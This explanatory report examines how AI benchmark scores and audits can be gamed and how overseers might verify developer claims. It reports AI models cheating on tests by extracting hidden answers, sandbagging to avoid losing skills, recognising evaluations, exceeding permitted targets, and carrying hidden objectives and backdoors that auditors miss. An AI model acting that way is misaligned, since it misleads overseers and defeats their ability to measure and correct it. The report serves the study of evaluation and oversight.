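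Testing many versions raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because different voters would have produced a slightly different result, and the standard error measures the typical size of that luck. Suppose ten versions have the same true quality, and their scores follow a bell curve around it. Let Φ(*z*) be the chance that one version scores less than *z* standard errors above its true value. The chance that all ten do so is Φ(*z*)¹⁰. Setting this to one half gives the median score of the best version:

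Φ(*z*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so Φ(*z*) = 0.933 and *z* = 1.5

If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a system and reports only the best score, that score has an even chance of being more than 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard errors too high. The average is 0.56 for the best of two versions, 2.0 for the best of 27 and 2.25 for the best of 50.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise. If the margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

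Arena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulations. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena pointed out that such numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the calculation above if the standard error is about 5 points. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Arena's estimate of the effect from luck alone is more believable than the simulations.

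Real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is good, and it is if the company then releases that model.

Meta submitted one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to Arena and released another to the public. The submitted version reached second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. It gave longer, more engaging answers than the public version, which The Decoder (2025) reported in 32nd place. Meta had labelled the high-scoring version experimental, but many users assumed it was the public one. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

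Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports that he said he had done almost no work on Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was leaving after a dispute over the company's direction. The mismatch between the two versions of Maverick is well documented, but the evidence that Meta meant to mislead people comes largely from him.

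Arena has since changed its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that shows a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes dilute the luck in the old score but don't remove it. If Arena averages 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, half of the boost from luck remains.

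Companies can still test many versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Even if Arena published only the number of versions each company tested, readers could work out how much of a score could be luck.

### Knowing the questions

A model that has seen a test's questions in training can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark OpenAI funded, was about how much of it the company could see. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions of all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. Epoch's contract required it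 to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement.

OpenAI would receive the questions for the 50 held-out problems, but not the answers. Romer called this an illusion of a fair test, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. He was right that withholding only the answers is a weak safeguard. But he wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of its o3 model. Epoch published its own result in April 2025. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that o3 scored about 10%, against the 25% OpenAI had claimed.

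The gap does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Epoch said OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI first tested.

Comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has and hasn't seen is a better check. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 hardest problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back (50%). If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those. Epoch found no evidence of this. But the held-back problems may simply have been easier, which could hide a small advantage on the ones OpenAI could see. Epoch could test for this by giving both sets to a rival company's model. If that model shows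 the same gap, OpenAI's access probably made no difference.

Many developers' models learned the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, probably without anyone planning it. The tasks come from public software projects that developers also use as training data. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one AI model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of at least some tasks.

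OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 tasks. Some had automatic checks that rejected correct answers, for example. A model that had never seen the answers should fail most of the flawed tasks and so score no higher than about 84%. Passing a flawed task can therefore be a sign that a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a detail that was missing from the task but appeared in the software's later release notes.

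OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can also raise its score. Companies receive the requests that visitors type to their models on Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, the large gain on ArenaHard and little gain elsewhere suggest that the model learned the test more than the underlying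 skill.

### Choosing the test setup

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It gives the model the questions and determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that humans can solve (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

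With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. These features affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With that setting turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% using OpenAI's features, well above its best result on the standard harness.

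Both scores are accurate, but they support different claims. The 99.9% is more useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's features. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the 62.7%, because ARC Prize runs every model on the same standard harness. The figures become misleading when someone compares scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although Sol had used the standard harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake in its own coverage.

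A standard harness can also make a model look worse than it is. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup had lowered Sol's scores. This matters for safety as well as marketing, because a developer that wants to show that its model cannot do something dangerous benefits from a weak harness, while an attacker can build a better one. Evaluators should publish results from both harnesses with clear labels, as ARC Prize now does. For a claim about danger, the overseer should rely on the highest score anyone has achieved.

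### Choosing how to count cheating

Some AI models pass tests by exploiting flaws in them instead of doing the task. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated three results from the same data:

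| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

None of the three ways of counting cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure, METR's usual rule, may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting it as success treats finding an answer the same as working one out. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which makes the estimate extremely uncertain. METR said it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

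A developer that could choose among these three figures might use the highest to impress customers and the lowest to reassure a regulator worried that the model was too capable. METR avoided this problem by publishing all three. It relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI progress, to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

The American standards agency NIST argues that evaluators do not need to know whether a model meant to cheat. If the model solved a task in a way the evaluator did not intend, the test may not have measured what it was supposed to. NIST reports that when the company Scale AI blocked a website where models had been looking up benchmark answers, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

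Evaluators can also look for cheating directly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common tests that were impossible to pass honestly, so any pass revealed cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases. An evaluator can mix a few such tasks into a real test, decide in advance how to count suspicious passes, and publish the result under each reasonable way of counting them.

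### Showing a fair-looking substitute

An overseer may ask a company to explain a complicated system, such as one that approves loans. The company can respond with a simple set of rules that usually gives the same answers. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that such a substitute can make an unfair system look fair. They trained models on real data about incomes and reoffending, then used a computer to search for simple rules that closely matched each model's decisions while treating groups more equally than the model did.

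Suppose a lender's system considers 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. It approves 300 from A and 200 from B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The lender explains the system with a substitute that rejects 50 of the approved applicants from A and approves 50 of the rejected applicants from B. The substitute approves 250 from each group, so it shows no gap, but it still agrees with the real system on 900 of the 1,000 decisions. The lender could truthfully say that its explanation is 90% accurate.

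The overseer can prevent this by measuring fairness on the lender's actual decisions. If it has only the substitute and a sample of real decisions, it should look at the cases where the two disagree. Honest simplification would probably produce errors in both directions. In the example, the errors all make group A look worse off than it was and group B look better off, which is a strong sign that someone chose the rules to look fair.

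Research on fairwashing shows that it is possible, but does not measure how many companies do it. A company might also choose a misleading explanation by accident if it tried several and preferred the one that looked best.

### When the model recognises the test

All these methods depend on people's choices, but a model's own behaviour can also distort a test, much as Volkswagen's software did. Anthropic's 7.6% for Claude Mythos Preview is one of the few published rates of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The figure covers only recognition that Anthropic's methods could detect, so the true rate may be higher. METR reported "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no rate.

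Test recognition weakens a safety claim most when the model always behaves well in tests it recognises, because those tests then provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise. If such a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 7.6% of them, 924 useful tests remain, and the highest plausible failure rate under the rule of three rises only from 0.30% to 0.32%. If it recognises 90%, only 100 useful tests remain and the rate rises to 3%.

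A low average rate of test recognition can also be falsely reassuring, because the model may still recognise the tests that matter most. For example, it might rarely recognise ordinary questions as tests but nearly always recognise a staged request for help with a weapon. Developers should therefore report the rate for each kind of test, along with how often the model behaved differently when it recognised one.

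Sandbagging makes a model look less capable instead of better behaved. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models arithmetic questions along with documents about what would happen after the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when it had reason to do well, but 34% when the documents said that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The model is now old, and the experiment set up an obvious reason to underperform. The result therefore shows that a low score can be a poor guide to ability, but not how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

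An overseer can look for sandbagging by comparing scores on related tasks. A model that writes excellent software but fails at simple hacking tasks deserves further study. The comparison isn't conclusive, since developers sometimes remove dangerous skills on purpose. Studying the model's internals may help distinguish sandbagging from deliberate removal, though this requires more access.

The same uncertainty affects good results. When OpenAI announced Astra, it described a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that checked whether a model given a very hard task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without its production safeguards, and the strength of the evidence depends on the number of runs.

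Astra may really be better behaved, but METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in bad behaviour might mean that models had learned to avoid detection. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could catch problems. A model could get a perfect score on the developer's own test either by staying within its limits or by recognising the scenario.

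Researchers disagree about how serious this problem already is. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that people are losing the ability to test how models behave when they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Both could be right, because a model can recognise tests without using that knowledge to pursue a plan. But if a model can recognise tests, they are less useful for showing that it has no plan.

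### A test that is hard to game

An overseer can make most of these methods much harder to use by combining four precautions. None requires trusting the developer's account of its own results, though each has drawbacks and leaves some problems unsolved.

1. Use private questions. An independent organisation writes new questions and keeps both the questions and the answers from the developer. This is expensive because experts have to write and check them, and outsiders cannot help to find mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can also record the questions during the test, so the overseer needs new ones for the next model. Private questions do not stop a developer from training on similar material.

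2. Register every run in advance. Before testing starts, the evaluator publishes the number of runs and model versions, the harness, and the rules for marking and for handling cheating. Afterwards it publishes every result, including failed and abandoned runs. Covering several settings costs more than picking one. ARC Prize's listed costs for Astra, at six reasoning levels on each of two harnesses, add up to about $359,000. A plan may also turn out to be wrong, as when an unexpected form of cheating appears, so the evaluator should be able to change it openly and report the results under the old rules too. Registration cannot reveal practice runs that the developer did privately on its own questions.

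3. Sample the conditions of real use. The evaluator draws tasks at random from real customers' requests, and runs them with the filters, tools and computing power that customers get. This makes the test harder to recognise and prevents the developer from choosing an unusually favourable setup. The evaluator has to protect customers' privacy, and before release it can only use requests made to older models. Random requests will include few serious attacks, so it also needs a separate test by people trying to cause harm. A model may still notice that a request is artificial if the evaluator has altered it to remove personal details.

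4. Have someone else repeat part of the test. A second team, which the developer did not choose, reruns a random share of the tasks and marks the answers without seeing the first results. This takes time that evaluators often don't get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, told NPR's readers through its published disclosure that it had four working days to assess Astra, although the standard it follows says at least 20 are often necessary. A rerun can catch lucky scores and false reports, but a flawed question will be flawed both times, and a model that recognises the test may recognise it again. The second team also needs proof that it is testing the same model.

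## How much access does an auditor need to find a hidden flaw?

The access an auditor needs depends on the flaw. Asking a model enough questions can show whether it treats two groups unequally, but an auditor may have to look inside the model to tell whether the developer has swapped one answer for another. If a skilled developer planted the flaw, even full access may not be enough. In experiments where researchers hid flaws in models, looking inside has helped auditors less than many people expected.

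### What each level of access allows

Auditors with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside evaluations work this way. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a few examples.

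*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information about how the developer built and uses the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, and attacks found by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well | Attacks guided by how close the model came to a forbidden answer |
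| White-box | All internals, and the ability to fine-tune | Calculated attacks, study of the model's workings, and a search for dormant skills |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data and internal test results | Tracing a problem to its cause, and testing what the developer overlooked |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can't rule out a failure without making further assumptions. These auditors also can't test a model separately from its filters. If they get a harmless answer, the model may be safe, or a filter may have blocked a dangerous answer that would return if the developer removed the filter. An auditor with white-box access can test the model alone and calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of guessing.

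One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by echoing their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. It isn't proof, since a better program might succeed.

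Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, which is compatible with the view that it is often insufficient. They point out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and provides evidence about the actual system. But they say the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong, because the guarantee fails if the model detects the test or the developer recognises the auditor's account.

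Auditors also need information and enough time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update. They would reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for cases such as a very large jump in capability, or a release that depends on the results. They note that two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week.

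### Games with a known answer

Researchers can test how much access helps by hiding a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an "auditing game" in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model questions failed.

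This result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only one game, and the team without access may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also can't show whether access to the weights or to the training data explains the difference.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They took 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or giving only praise to Anthropic's researchers, and trained each into four models in different ways, making 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

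The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. This was a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models trained harder not to confess. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

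Part of the problem was that the agent used the tools badly. One model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. A white-box tool showed the agent that the model's activations involved competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, produced false confessions. A human expert or a more capable agent might get more from the same tools, so the results don't show that internals contain little useful evidence.

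In another way the test was too easy, because the agent knew that every model was hiding something. Even when it succeeded, at least some of its ten guesses were usually wrong. A real auditor who made ten accusations hoping that one was right would be of little use to a regulator.

Black-box tools can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party in narrow circumstances. Five black-box techniques had a detection rate of 0%, even when the auditors knew what triggered the behaviour. The rate rose only modestly when they also knew whom the model favoured. Each technique produced only 30 replies per model at each stage, so a zero for one technique on one model is weak evidence, but all five failed on all the models.

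Sandbagging has been just as hard to detect. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A second team had 160 hours of working time to find them by reading transcripts, varying the questions and examining activations. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The first team had given those three odd behaviors to confuse it.

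The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

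An evaluator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to detect sandbagging. It can fine-tune the model and use the higher score, though fine-tuning requires more than black-box access. Taylor and colleagues warn that this may work less well on a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals than on their models, which they trained directly to underperform. Their game also involved only one team of auditors, so its scores are weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general.

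### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how far it could see into the audited model, and how many of that model's answers it had.

The auditor's first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two categories) on artificial data and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 answers at a time. With a reasonably large auditor, more answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but seeing more of the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

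A gap in approval rates between groups shows up in a model's outputs, so the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. Suppose a lender approves about half of the applicants in each group. If an auditor checks 50 random decisions per group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 10 percentage points. Checking 5,000 per group reduces it to 1 point, without any access to the lender's model.

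The second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. Like fairwashing, this gives the auditor false evidence about what the system does. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's decision but kept its confidence about the same.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When the auditor saw only the model's decisions, its AUROC was about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Seeing the layer of internal calculations nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.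 These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable. Once the auditor could see inside the model, more data also helped, but only up to about 100 questions per model.

In the third task, the auditor tried to detect lies by four large language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion weights. The auditor trained on transcripts in which the models had either told the truth or followed an instruction to lie. Its average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added little. More transcripts could make up for the missing layers for Mistral's model, but not for the other three.

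The detector did much worse on kinds of lie it hadn't trained on, such as pretending not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With all the data and full access, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. More training data often made this worse, probably because the detector learned signs of the instruction to lie that don't appear in other lies.

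A fall in AUROC to 0.67 would make the detector almost useless for finding rare lies. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the alarm to go off for 1% of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 72 of the 100 lies and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A detector with an AUROC of 0.67 would raise as many false alarms but catch only about 4 lies.

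Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with only five inputs and artificial data, so their exact numbers shouldn't guide rules for large commercial models. A better detector might also do more with the same resources. On the other hand, the study's charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the detectors look somewhat better than they would in a typical run. The finding that the value of access depends on the task is more dependable because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, while a well-chosen false answer looks just like a true one from outside.

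### Flaws that full access can't reveal

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its secret key change a model's answer by slightly changing the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval. The bank would find nothing wrong in its tests, because ordinary applications don't contain those changes.

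Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about such backdoors. The first is that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that an auditor who has black-box access but not the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern computer security does.

The second result covers white-box access, but only for two simple ways of training a model. Even with the weights and the training data, an auditor can't tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. This proof assumes certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for a large class of deeper networks,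 where even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones.

These theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model free of backdoors. They don't show that any developer has planted one. A developer who plants one clumsily or leaves evidence in emails could still be caught, and the theorems don't apply to accidental flaws. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another proof that covers some language models, but they say its method is far from practical. None of these white-box proofs applies to an ordinary commercial language model, so it is unknown whether a developer could hide a backdoor equally well in one.

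Removing a backdoor doesn't always require detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5 safely, a user can pick a random number, such as 31, and ask the program for 7 + 31 and 5 − 31. The user then asks it to add the results, 38 and −26, which gives 12. Each attempt can go wrong, but if the user repeats it with many random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right. Whoever planted the errors can't target 7 + 5, because the user never asks the program to add those two numbers directly.

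This method needs only black-box access, but it works because a known formula links the answer to one addition problem with the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of formula. Nobody has a formula that links the safe answer to one request with the safe answers to random other requests, so the method offers no such guarantee for a chatbot.

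### Secrets, theft and privacy

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and a competitor could learn a lot from its training methods. Charnock and colleagues note that even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards, or carry ideas from one company to another. Training data may contain personal information. Supervising auditors also takes employees' time.

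The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. It adds that repeating all of a company's tests may be infeasible if doing so would expose trade secrets or systems that the company can't share securely. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues show that outputs are sometimes enough, as in their fairness results, but not always, as in their results on manipulated answers.

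Most of these objections concern giving auditors a copy of the model, which auditors rarely need. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model. Making such a system both flexible and secure is still an open problem, because the results of enough tests might allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Cryptographic methods might eventually let auditors check some claims without seeing the developer's secrets.

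Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, which also have dangerous secrets. Confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts can further reduce the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a rival, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers. This is a good answer to the concern about leaks, but the developer still controls the computers, so auditors need some way to confirm that they are examining the real model.

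When a developer still refuses to reveal a model's internals, Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor could ask for more data or computing power instead. If the claim is about fairness, the developer could protect its secrets by offering 100,000 answers instead of the weights, and the auditor would lose little. The same offer would serve the auditor poorly if the developer was suspected of swapping answers, because in their experiment no number of answers made up for seeing only the model's decisions. The auditor therefore has to decide which claim to check before agreeing to the terms of access.

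## Can cryptography or hardware replace trust in the developer?

Cryptography and secure hardware can replace trust in the developer about which model ran and what score it got, but they can't show that a good score means the model is safe. The most advanced cryptographic proofs now cover a model with 400 billion weights, but making them takes about 70 times as much computing as running the model. Secure chips should require less computing, though their users have to trust the chip's maker.

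Suppose an auditor tests model A and finds it acceptable. A hospital then pays to use model A over the internet, sends a patient's record and gets back a summary. Nothing in the summary shows which model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling the hospital. It could send requests to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights less precisely, drop the start of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar request.

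### Fixing the weights with a hash

The developer can start by committing to model A, which means running its weights through a hash function and publishing the resulting short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find other weights with the same hash, or to work out the weights from it. Hashing takes little compute and works for a model of any size.

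If the developer later shows the weights to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that the weights haven't changed. The hospital never sees the weights, so it can't do this. A dishonest developer could publish the hash of model A and run model B. The hospital needs evidence that the answer it received came from the model whose hash was published.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

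A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. A developer can use one to prove that the weights with a given hash produce a given answer to a given question, while keeping the weights secret. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a method in which the developer computes the hash inside the proof, so the same hidden weights must both match the hash and produce the answer.

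The checker does not have to repeat the whole calculation, because a random check can catch a wrong result with far less work. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a server claims that *WX* = *Y*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying *W* by *X* in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a column *r* of 1,000 random numbers and test whether

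*W*(*Xr*) = *Yr*

This takes only three million multiplications. Some proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime near two billion, which gives the test at most about a one in two billion chance of missing even one wrong entry in *Y*. Real proofs use more elaborate versions of this idea that work without the checker seeing *W*.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to verify test scores. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the model on a test and makes a proof for each answer. Anyone can then check the proofs and add up the score. A customer who later doubts an answer can demand a proof that it came from weights with the same hash.

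The method was slow. The largest language model tested had only 250,000 weights, and each proof covered a single token (a word or part of a word). Proving the results of a test with 1,000 one-token answers would have taken 32 days on one machine. As late as November 2025, *DiFR* called zero-knowledge proofs impractical for commercial services, citing a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

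A year later, Anthropic and several outside partners released FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for proving longer replies. The two systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

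| System | Size of model | Time to make proofs | Time to check one | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 weights | 46 minutes for 1 token | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |

Running a model with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models) as running it with ordinary software, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The developer also spends 39 minutes making a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which covers about 16 million requests.

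Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. It needs exact arithmetic, so it proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services normally use rounded decimals and pick tokens partly at random. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number version at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or use a looser check that would make cheating easier. Solberg adds that by default each proof checks only one token, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes.

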